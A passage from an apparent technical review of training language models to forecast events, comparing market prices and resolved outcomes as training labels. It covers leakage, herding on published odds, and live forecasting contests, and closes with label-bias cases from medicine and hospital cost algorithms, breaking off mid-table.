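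In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. They add that prices have another advantage because a market supplies many of them along the way, while an outcome arrives once, at the end, and gives little indication of which search or step of reasoning helped.

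### Whether a model trained on prices can beat the market

Lee and colleagues argue that training only on market prices makes it hard for a model to outperform the market, because the model scores best by matching those prices, including the bias that traders share.

The model can still beat individual prices by averaging out their random error, much as the strong models described earlier outperformed the weak supervisors that labelled their training data. If a single price has a bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0025, its expected squared error is 0.0029. A model that had learned the average price for such questions would have only the 0.0004 that comes from the bias. The model can probably improve more on prices in thinly traded markets, where one large bet can move the price. In heavily traded markets, most of the remaining error may be shared across prices, and averaging can't remove shared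 error. The model also needs roughly the same information as the traders, or it will lose more accuracy by missing news than it gains by averaging.

Training only on outcomes has a different risk. Lee and colleagues warn that forecasts may drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training, which they take as a sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly. They suggest stopping training early. The drift could come from repeated passes over the same questions, which let the model memorise the answers, or from the normalisation fault in GRPO described in the previous section. Stopping early would limit the drift in either case, but correcting the incentive would require removing the GRPO fault.

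### A test with coin flips

Levy compared the two kinds of label in his Oxford thesis, beginning with a task where he knew the true probabilities. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. He then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in three ways:

- **True probability.** If the answer was 60, the model got a higher reward the closer it came to 60.
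- **Coin flip.** If the answer was 60, the label was 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, just as an event with a 60% chance either happens or doesn't.
- **Format only.** The model got a reward for laying out its answer correctly, whatever the number.

| Reward | Share of problems answered correctly after 512 examples |
|---|---|
| True probability | About 75% |
| Coin flip | About 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs |
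| Format only | About 67.5% |

Levy concluded that the noise in the coin flips usually did active harm. The evidence for that is weak, because the gap between coin flips and no information is only one standard deviation. In one early run, the model trained on coin flips did nearly as well as the one trained on true probabilities. The 10-point advantage of true probabilities over coin flips is more convincing, at four standard deviations.

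However, the test shows only how well a perfect price would work, because the first label had no bias or random error. A closer imitation of a market would have shifted the answers by a consistent rule, such as adding 5 to every answer above 50. The model would probably have learned the shifted answers quickly and got those problems wrong.

Another possible cause of the coin-flip result is GRPO's normalisation fault. In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy writes that he had not known about the fault and that it weakens his results for outcome labels. We therefore can't tell how much of the harm came from noise and how much from the algorithm.

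### Training on 512 Polymarket prices

Encouraged by the arithmetic test, Levy trained models on the prices of the 512 Polymarket questions described earlier. Each model received a short news summary written by another language model and output a probability. He measured progress on the last 128 questions, scoring each model before it trained on them. The table gives the cross-entropy between the models' forecasts and the market prices, where lower is better.

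| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.66 | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.98 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.00 | 0.41 ± 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 ± 0.10 | Not trained |

All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, though it is a much larger model. Leaked prices can't explain this, because only four of the 512 summaries contained the market price or a number close to it, and those four could have changed the gap by at most 0.04.

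Larger models did no better than smaller ones after training. Levy thinks the short summaries limited the performance of all the models. When he supplied longer summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more than the small trained models did, which supports that explanation.

The main weakness is that the thesis measured success against market prices, the same kind of label the models were trained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not been trained to predict Polymarket prices. The results therefore show that small models can quickly learn to predict what Polymarket traders think, but not whether they became better at predicting events.

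We also can't tell from the scores how close the models came to copying the market. Cross-entropy stays above zero even when a forecast equals the price. A perfect copy scores 0.67 when the price is 0.6 and about 0.04 when it is 0.006. A model that scored 0.31 could therefore have matched the prices almost exactly or missed them by some margin, depending on how many prices were close to 0 or 1.

### Outcome-trained models that settled at 50%

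Levy had also tried training models on the outcomes of real events, using resolved questions from two forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus. He let the models look up versions of Wikipedia articles from before each question's date. The models consistently ended up forecasting 50% for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. He attributed the 50% forecasts to noise in the outcomes.

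Noise may have contributed, but the labels were not the only difference between this experiment and the one with prices. The questions came from other sites, and the models had to find their own evidence in Wikipedia instead of reading a news summary. If they found little useful evidence, moving their forecasts to 50% would have been sensible. A model that forecasts 90% on questions where it is right only half the time has an average Brier score of 0.41, and it can improve that score by becoming less confident.

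GRPO can then keep the model there, because identical forecasts get identical scores and so provide no training signal. The normalisation fault is a less obvious explanation, since it usually pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

Turtel and colleagues used outcomes to train a model with 14 billion parameters that matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1, so the noise in outcomes can be overcome.

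### Levy's change of mind

Levy has since switched from prices to outcomes. He now reports that training on the prices of heavily traded questions quickly improves forecasts on such questions but carries over poorly to other kinds. He thinks this happens because popular questions attract a lot of commentary, so the model learns to find a good forecast online instead of working one out. This helps little on questions few people have written about.

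This is one practitioner's report, with no published comparison in which only the label changed. By the time he switched to outcomes, he was also using a much larger model with better tools for searching old news and archived web pages. These changes could explain much of the later improvement.

The explanation is plausible, though, because it follows from what the reward measures. If the label is the price, published odds are better evidence than any fact about the event. A model that finds an article quoting odds of 60% on the bill can get a nearly perfect score without reading the document about the committee chair, so it would learn to herd. Under an outcome reward, published odds are still useful, but the model gains by departing from them when it has better evidence.

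A developer could test the explanation by removing every mention of odds and forecasts from the search results. A model that relies on published odds should then lose much of its accuracy on popular questions, while one that reasons from the facts should lose less.

Poor transfer would be a serious drawback of training on prices. Where a liquid market exists, anyone can look up the price, so a model that predicts it adds little. The model would be most valuable on questions without a market, where Levy found that the training helped least.

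### Combining prices and outcomes in training

Developers have combined outcomes and crowd forecasts in training for some time. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used outcomes to select training examples and crowd forecasts to avoid extreme predictions in those examples.

1. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 16 forecasts, with reasoning, for each question at each of several dates.
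2. They kept only forecasts with a better Brier score than the crowd's.
3. They discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's.
4. They averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's and fine-tuned GPT-4 to produce the reasoning followed by this average.

Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed both filters, and the researchers trained on the most recent 6,000.

The last two steps were meant to prevent overconfidence. To see why step 2 could cause it, suppose the crowd correctly gives events an 80% chance, and the model forecasts 70% and 90% equally often. Only the 90% forecasts beat the crowd when an event happens, and only the 70% forecasts do when it doesn't. The selected forecasts therefore average 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. Averaging them with the crowd's forecast brings this down to 83%, which is still slightly too high.

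Step 3 can discard good forecasts, because a forecaster who has found something the crowd missed may be far from the crowd. If the model reads about the committee chair and forecasts 0.4 while the crowd's forecast is 0.6, the rule discards the model's forecast even if the bill fails. The training therefore favours small improvements on the crowd's forecast and excludes the largest ones.

The complete system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.149 for the crowd. Part of the small gain from fine-tuning may have come from combining the forecasts of two different models, since the version without fine-tuning used only one. By May 2026, general-purpose models were approaching the crowd's accuracy on Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

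Lee and colleagues propose a more direct mixture, which rewards the model for matching the outcome and penalises it for departing from the price. In terms of squared error, the model would minimise

(1 − λ)(forecast − outcome)² + λ(forecast − price)².

The best forecast is then (1 − λ) times the true probability plus λ times the price. With λ = 0.5, the best forecast for the bill is 0.65, so half of the crowd's bias remains no matter how many outcomes the model is trained on.

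The weight on the price should therefore fall as comparable outcomes accumulate. If the random errors in prices are independent of the luck in outcomes, the best weight is

*p*(1 − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*) + *v* + *nb*²).

For a bias of 0.10, this is 94% with one comparable question, 50% with 21, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. Mixing the two labels helps most when they are about equally good. With 21 questions, the typical error is 0.07 for the mixture and 0.10 for either label alone. The formula also supports Lee and colleagues' suggestion to give less weight to markets with few participants, because *v* is larger there.

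They also propose showing the model the price and rewarding it only for matching the outcome. The model could then learn how far to trust the market, for instance that a parlay priced at 0.30 wins about 24% of the time, and its forecasts need not stay biased in the long run. But a model that always sees a price may learn little beyond adjusting prices, so the developer should also train it on questions without a price.

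Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed label in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. They trained a small model to correct another model's forecasts, using 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. One part of the training penalty compared the small model's forecast with the outcome. The other compared its estimate of how uncertain the probability was with the spread of human forecasts. Outcomes alone give little information about how uncertain a probability is. A forecaster who is sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time gets the same score as one who thinks the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, if both forecast 60%.

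Training on both human forecasts and outcomes consistently made the model better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't than training on outcomes alone. This held across a broad range of weights for the forecasts and outcomes. It is evidence that crowd opinion can help even when the developer has thousands of outcomes.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the crowd's judgement at the time of the question. Polymarket doesn't publish individual forecasts, so Dai and colleagues used the spread of prices between a market's opening and its close. Some of those prices reflected later news, so the mixed label probably contained some of the information that Lee and colleagues wanted to get from later prices.

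### Averaging past outcomes before training

A developer can also reduce the noise in outcomes without using a market. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at any point in an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding the model according to who won the game failed, so they instead used the past win rate of teams in similar situations as the target.

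Suppose a team is three points ahead with five minutes left, and teams in that position have won 70% of past games. If this team loses, its outcome label is 0, while a label averaged over the past games is still 0.7. The averaged label comes entirely from outcomes, but the developer averages them before training instead of leaving that to thousands of training steps. The label's typical error is about 0.05 with 100 past games and about 0.01 with 2,000. A fixed target like this also avoids GRPO's normalisation fault.

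Singh and colleagues found a second problem besides noise. When the model reasoned in writing first, training on the final probability made its reasoning incoherent. They solved this by having the model answer directly, or by having the training adjust only the forecast and not the reasoning before it. The model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading model without this training.

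The model was well calibrated, but the betting market had a slightly better Brier score, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the model didn't have. A simple statistical table of past results matched the model's Brier score, so using a language model didn't improve accuracy on this task.

Averaged labels can also be biased. If the developer groups games by score and time alone, a team whose quarterback has just been injured gets the same label as one at full strength. A model that lowers its forecast after reading about the injury loses reward, just as it would with a market price as the label if traders had missed the news. Narrower groups reduce this bias but contain fewer games, which makes the labels noisier.

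The number of past games also limits how much a developer can rely on outcomes as labels. All the plays in a game share one result, so a hundred similar plays from the same game count as only one outcome. Football has many seasons of past games, but a parliament may have considered only a few bills like the one being forecast. In that case, a market price may be the best label available until there are more outcomes.

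## How well outcome-trained forecasters do

Several teams have trained language models on the outcomes of thousands of resolved questions. Training improved all of these models, but it is harder to tell whether any of them learned something the crowd didn't already know, because a model can also score well by using leaked answers or copying the crowd's odds.

### The training pipeline

The teams follow much the same procedure.

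1. **Collect resolved questions.** Some teams take them from Polymarket. Others have a language model write questions from news articles.
2. **Choose a forecast date and hide everything published after it.** The events should also be more recent than the model's pretraining text, or the model may simply remember what happened.
3. **Sample several forecasts**, typically four or eight per question. Some models read a prepared packet of news, while others search for their own evidence.
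4. **Score each forecast against the outcome**, usually with the Brier score.
5. **Update the model**, then move on to the next batch.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters that matched o1. They showed it the questions in chronological order and each one only once, because a second pass taught it the outcomes instead of how to forecast them. They also encountered GRPO's normalisation fault. With the standard method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when they left out the division by the standard deviation. But without the division, the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for both.

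News articles can supply far more questions than prediction markets do, and the questions don't have to be yes-or-no. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 articles into 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They argue that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards because bad reasoning still has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer.

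OpenForecaster, the model Chandak and colleagues trained, gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is correct. If the true probability is *p* and the model reports *q* = *p*, the reward that Damani and colleagues used averages *p*². That reward gives little incentive to improve answers to hard questions, because raising *p* from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a further point for a correct answer, which increases the gain from the same improvement to 0.0575. Reporting *q* = *p* still gives the best expected score.

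### Six trained models

Turtel's group also produced *Future-as-Label*, which uses questions written from news. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes work by Mantic, a forecasting startup. The models in the table from Afifi's and Ye's teams search for their own evidence. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Study | Model trained | Training questions | Reward | Test questions | Result |
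|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated | Brier | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier score 0.215 → 0.190 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Logarithmic | 293 from Metaculus | Brier score 0.247 → 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000 generated | Correctness and Brier | Generated, from May to August 2025 | Competitive with much larger commercial models |
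| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Brier | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Metaculus score 38.6 → 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier | 265 from Polymarket | Brier score 0.254 after training |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events from Polymarket, on several dates each | Brier | 230 events, on several dates each | Brier score 0.731 → 0.626, on the scale from 0 to 2 |

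We can't rank the models by these scores because each team used different test questions. Comparisons within each study are more useful, though many of the leads are small.

Turtel and colleagues' final model, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190 against 0.202 for o1. This lead was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. A second version, trained with the modified GRPO, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not significant. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

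*Future-as-Label* reports that training improved the model's Brier score on the Metaculus questions by 27% and cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. The trained model also beat an untrained one with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. But the model started out weak, with a score of 0.247 before training, barely better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The study didn't compare its model with the Metaculus crowd.

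Afifi and colleagues report that their model scored better than every leading model they tested, with 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. This lead is too small to distinguish from chance. Their test had 265 questions and Turtel's had 1,265, so if the forecasts differ about as much as they did in Turtel's test, the standard error is more than twice as large and a lead of 0.002 is roughly a fifth of it. Both models also did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, although the crowd's score of 0.189 shows that the questions were at least partly predictable. Training had a clearer effect on how often the model submitted a forecast, which rose from 79% of questions to nearly all of them, and on its calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also cost about a twentieth as much to run as Opus.

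Training moved Mantic's model from below all the leading models to marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. The model used research Mantic's search agents had prepared beforehand. Without that research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the model never scored as high as the untrained version did with them.

Ye and colleagues trained their model to forecast each event on several dates, so one outcome could be used to score about four forecasts. This lowered the Brier score to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on the same events with one date each. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event resolved. The trained model came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624, but 230 events are too few to tell which is the better forecaster.

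Ye and colleagues also applied OpenForecaster's method to the same base model. The trained model scored 0.765 on their main test, slightly worse than the untrained model. The method trains models on prepared evidence, and the trained model made about a third fewer searches and other tool calls. Training a model to interpret evidence therefore doesn't necessarily teach it to gather enough.

Some of these authors have a commercial interest in the results. Turtel works at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the kind of question generation that both of his group's studies used. Mantic sells forecasts, and Thinking Machines sells the training service that Mantic used. Independent replications would therefore be useful, and *Future-as-Label* released its data and model publicly, which should make them easier.

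### Leaks from the future

All six tests used past events, so information from after the forecast date could have reached the models. A web page may have an old date but include later edits. A search engine may rank an article highly because of what happened afterwards. A question written from an article about an event may hint at how it ended.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose that in June a developer collects resolved questions like "Will the bill pass by December?" The collection will include bills that have already passed but not those still under debate, so nearly every answer is "yes". A model could score very well by learning this pattern, and would then be far too confident that new bills will pass. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed by the time of collection. They also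 had another model, o3, look for news that should not have been available. They did not apply these extra checks to the training questions.

A model learns to look for giveaways instead of evidence when answers leak into its training data. When Chandak and colleagues left in questions that hinted at their own answers, training made the model worse at forecasting. They took evidence from fixed monthly snapshots of news instead of a search engine, and used only news from at least a month before each question resolved.

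However, strict filters can also block information a model needs. Afifi and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and the model forecast largely from material about the 2024 election and earlier. If this happened often, it could help explain why all the models in that test did so badly.

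Mantic's test has a different weakness. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model could therefore have learned things that no forecaster could have known at the time, such as who was still in office later. In the other five studies, the test period came after the training period.

### Copying published odds

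A model that can search may find a market price, either on the market's own site or in a news story. Using that price is sensible under an outcome reward, but the score then reflects the market's accuracy more than the model's own ability.

In tests by Afifi and colleagues, letting the models see prices moved every model's score towards the crowd's 0.189, to between 0.186 and 0.215. Hiding the prices worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the small model's by about 0.04, whether or not it had been trained. These effects were several times larger than any effect of training, so a developer could reverse a ranking by choosing which models see the price.

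For their main results, they hid the price tools and blocked prediction-market sites. Turtel and colleagues gave their model news headlines but no prices. The questions in *Future-as-Label* and OpenForecaster's training set came from news, so they had no market price. Ye and colleagues restricted their model to a news archive. The models could still have seen odds quoted in an article, and Mantic doesn't mention removing such odds in its account of its research phase.

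### Whether the models add to the market price

A model can outperform other models and still be less accurate than the market price. Even then, its forecasts can contain information that the price doesn't reflect. We can test for this by combining the model's forecast with the price and checking whether the combination is more accurate than the price alone.

Let *G* be the model's Brier score minus the market's, and let *D* be the average squared distance between the model's forecasts and the prices. The best mixture gives the model a weight of

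(*D* − *G*)/(2*D*),

and improves on the market's Brier score by (*D* − *G*)²/(4*D*). The model therefore adds information if *D* is larger than *G*. A model that copies the price and adds random noise has a *D* equal to *G*, apart from chance, and gets no weight.

For Turtel's model, *G* is 0.039, so the model adds information if its forecasts typically differ from the price by more than about 20 percentage points. If the typical difference were 25 points, the best mixture would give the model a weight of 19% and lower the Brier score from 0.151 to about 0.149. The formula's results apply to the questions used to calculate them, so a developer should choose the weight on one set of questions and test it on another.

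Turtel and colleagues used simulated trading instead. For each question, the model bought one "yes" share if its forecast was above the price and one "no" share if it was below, paying an extra cent to cover costs. Its bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance.

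This is some evidence that the model adds information, but there are other possible explanations. Even the untrained model made a profit, so training can't be the whole reason. If "yes" shares were overpriced, as in the Polymarket sample described earlier, a model that leaned towards "no" would have made money even with no information about the events. Comparing the model with a rule that always buys "no" would help to test this explanation. The simulation also used the last quoted price, which may be out of date in a thinly traded market.

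Afifi and colleagues report less encouraging results. On 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%, their model scored 0.274 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.281, but the crowd did better than both, at 0.232. The model's lead over Opus was wider than on the full set, but with so few questions it could still be due to chance.

Ye and colleagues compared their model with the crowd using the logarithm of the probability each gave to the actual outcome. By that measure, the untrained model gave the outcome about 48% as much probability as the crowd did. Training raised this to about 67%, a large improvement that still left the model clearly behind.

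Mantic's model added information to other models' forecasts. The best mixture of five forecasts contained two from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Outcome training had made the model about as accurate as the leading models while keeping its errors less like theirs. But Mantic seems to have picked the mixture using the test questions, which makes the mixture look more accurate than it would be on new ones. The result also doesn't show that the model's forecasts contained information missing from the market's.

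### Live contests with human forecasters

Live contests avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI makes this point about ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms and half from databases, such as records of share prices.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the market questions alone. The institute warns that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects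 to using these old predictions as the baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions over the same period. The score is calculated by dividing the bot team's probability for the actual outcome by the professionals' probability, taking the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

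| Season | Score of the ten best bots against ten professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, gives the latest figures. The gap between the two teams was far from significant (*p* = 0.935). The implied standard error is about 3 points, so either team could be several points better than the other. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots.

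In its spring tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't have caught up by copying them. It also chose the ten best bots using other questions, so lucky guesses on the shared questions didn't decide which bots made the team. Bots also do well against larger fields of people. De Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup that August. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

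These contests show how good AI forecasting has become, but they are weak evidence for outcome training. Mantic's system beat the Metaculus community's forecast in autumn 2025 before Mantic had fine-tuned any model for forecasting. Cassi's system searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. In the spring Metaculus tournament, nine of the ten best bots whose makers answered a survey used GPT-5.4. Better general-purpose models and better search could account for most of the progress.

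A model can also match superforecasters without going beyond a consensus. ForecastBench normally includes a recent market price with each market question, and the superforecasters saw these prices too. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

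That comparison is slightly harsh, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price given in the question was ten days older. Still, three quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who repeated the older price.

Seeing the price helped the models. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price, on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50. Their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so many of these models would have done better by submitting it unchanged.

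Cassi's system is the most promising exception. Its Brier score was 0.022 better than that of the due-date price (*p* = 0.004). The superforecasters beat the price by 0.017, but on only 57 questions. Neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that this correction is too strict for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Cassi's result is thus fairly good evidence that an AI system can add to the market's information, but not that outcome training makes this possible.

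### Transfer to other questions

Training on one set of questions seems to help on others. *Future-as-Label* trained a model only on generated questions, and the model improved more on human-written Metaculus questions than on new generated ones. The paper suggests this may be because Metaculus questions get more news coverage. Ye and colleagues trained a model on Polymarket events, and it also improved on FutureX, a separate test, where its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

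Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on standard benchmarks outside forecasting, including science and factual questions. A plausible reason is that the model learned to express less confidence in general when its reasoning is shaky. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, a Brier term also reduced calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, which fits this explanation. But better calibration doesn't make a model more accurate. A model that gets 30% of science questions right becomes perfectly calibrated if it learns to assign 30% confidence to every answer.

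None of the six studies compared prices with outcomes as training labels for the same model, and none tested for herding by changing the facts while keeping the crowd's forecast fixed. So we don't know how accurate these models are when the crowd misses something.

The evidence also doesn't cover distant events. Afifi and colleagues used questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast, and those in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks. Forecasting well over a month may depend on skills that are less useful over twenty years, such as noticing that little usually changes.

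Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A developer could train a model on the elections that Democrats won and score its forecasts of a crash after each. With a proper scoring rule, this would reward an honest probability of a crash given a win. But it wouldn't show how the win affected that probability, because nobody observes the same year with a Democratic loss. An economic slump might also make both a Democratic win and a crash more likely, without either causing the other.

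Other questions never resolve, such as whether a past war was avoidable or whether a policy was fair. Outcome training can't reward a model for getting these right, and all the tests described here leave them out. A model may carry over its caution from forecasting to these questions, but without recorded answers we can't check whether a 70% estimate is too high or too low.

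## When the recorded outcome is not the truth

The experiments with forecasting models treated each resolved outcome as the truth. In practice, an outcome is an entry in a record, such as a pain score, a hospital bill or the settlement of a bet. Before training on it, a developer should ask what it measures, for whom it is missing, and who decides it. Sometimes the answers give reason to prefer the outcome to any panel of experts. In other cases they show a shared error that more data will not remove.

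### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Doctors commonly judge knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray, using the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress. Or the grade might miss painful damage, since its inventors developed it decades ago in white British populations.

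In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They used data from 2,877 patients for training and from 1,295 others for testing. Pain scores ran from 0 to 100, and Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The researchers then checked how much of this gap remained between patients whose knees were equally bad, first according to the radiologists' grade and then according to the network's prediction.

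| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | |
| Same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Same prediction from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

Much of the gap therefore reflected something visible in the X-ray that the grade leaves out. More radiologists would not have found it, because they would all have applied the same scale. A single patient's pain report is a very noisy label, and the network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. But averaging over thousands of knees largely removes that noise, and it does not recover what the scale omits.

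Pierson's team found that the network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial and income groups. This is good evidence that it was not just recognising race or poverty from the X-ray and predicting pain from that. The team could not work out which features of the knee the network was using.

How much the outcome label helped depended on which patients were in the training data. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

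The experts' labels were still useful. During training, the network also had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had marked, which steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Surgeons also need to know more than a patient's pain score. If hospitals used the network's measure of severity in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. But the study did not observe whether those patients would be in less pain after an operation, which is a separate outcome.

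### When experts discuss their verdicts

Many medical images have no equivalent of a pain score, so developers rely on a panel. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied how much the panel's procedure matters. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-grade scale from "none" to "proliferative". They first worked alone, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

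Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs. The final grade was more severe in 97 of these and milder in 16. The final grade was at least moderate disease for 210 photographs. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 in which the majority had seen no disease.

The majority thus erred mostly by missing disease, probably because it is easier to overlook a small lesion than to see one that isn't there. When Krause and colleagues compared the final verdicts with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, the most common reason for a difference was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A specialist who is the only one of three to notice the bulge will be outvoted, but in a discussion can point it out to the others.

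Discussion can also spread errors, as it did among Fukushima's language models. The specialists had an advantage because they each chose a grade before hearing the others' and could check a colleague's claim by looking at the photograph again. But they never discussed the photographs that all three agreed on. Any lesion that all three overlooked is therefore missing from the final verdict too, and the true number of misses may be higher.

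Verdicts reached through discussion are expensive, so the researchers obtained them for only 3,737 development photographs, while more than 1.6 million had ordinary grades. They trained on the ordinary grades and used the discussed verdicts to choose settings such as image resolution. They measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthier one. For moderate or worse disease, this rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one when discussed verdicts served as the answer key, and from 0.952 to 0.986 when the majority vote did. The improvement therefore looked smaller under the majority vote, the weaker key. The new model also had more training data and a different design, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the discussed verdicts.

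Whether patients later lose their sight may be no better a label than a panel's judgment, because doctors treat the patients with the worst eyes, and treatment often saves their sight. A model trained on later blindness could learn that some badly damaged eyes are at low risk, when the risk is low only because doctors treated them.

### An accurate record of the wrong thing

The best-known case against an outcome label is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan also worked on the knee study, so the two papers don't come from rival camps. The algorithm uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient will cost the next year. Sicker people generally cost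 more, and insurers record costs thoroughly.

It predicted cost well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. With the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. The paper suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own biases.

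A model can predict cost accurately and still misjudge how ill patients are, as a simplified example shows. Suppose care costs $1,000 per illness in one group and $790 in another. A patient with 3.8 illnesses in the first group then costs almost the same as a patient with 4.8 illnesses in the second, about $3,800. A perfect predictor of cost must give them almost the same score. More data would not fix this, because it would only improve the predictions of cost. In the formula for random and shared error, an outcome label has a *b* of zero only if it records what the developer wants to know.

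Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training three new predictors in the same way on the same patients, then looking at the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
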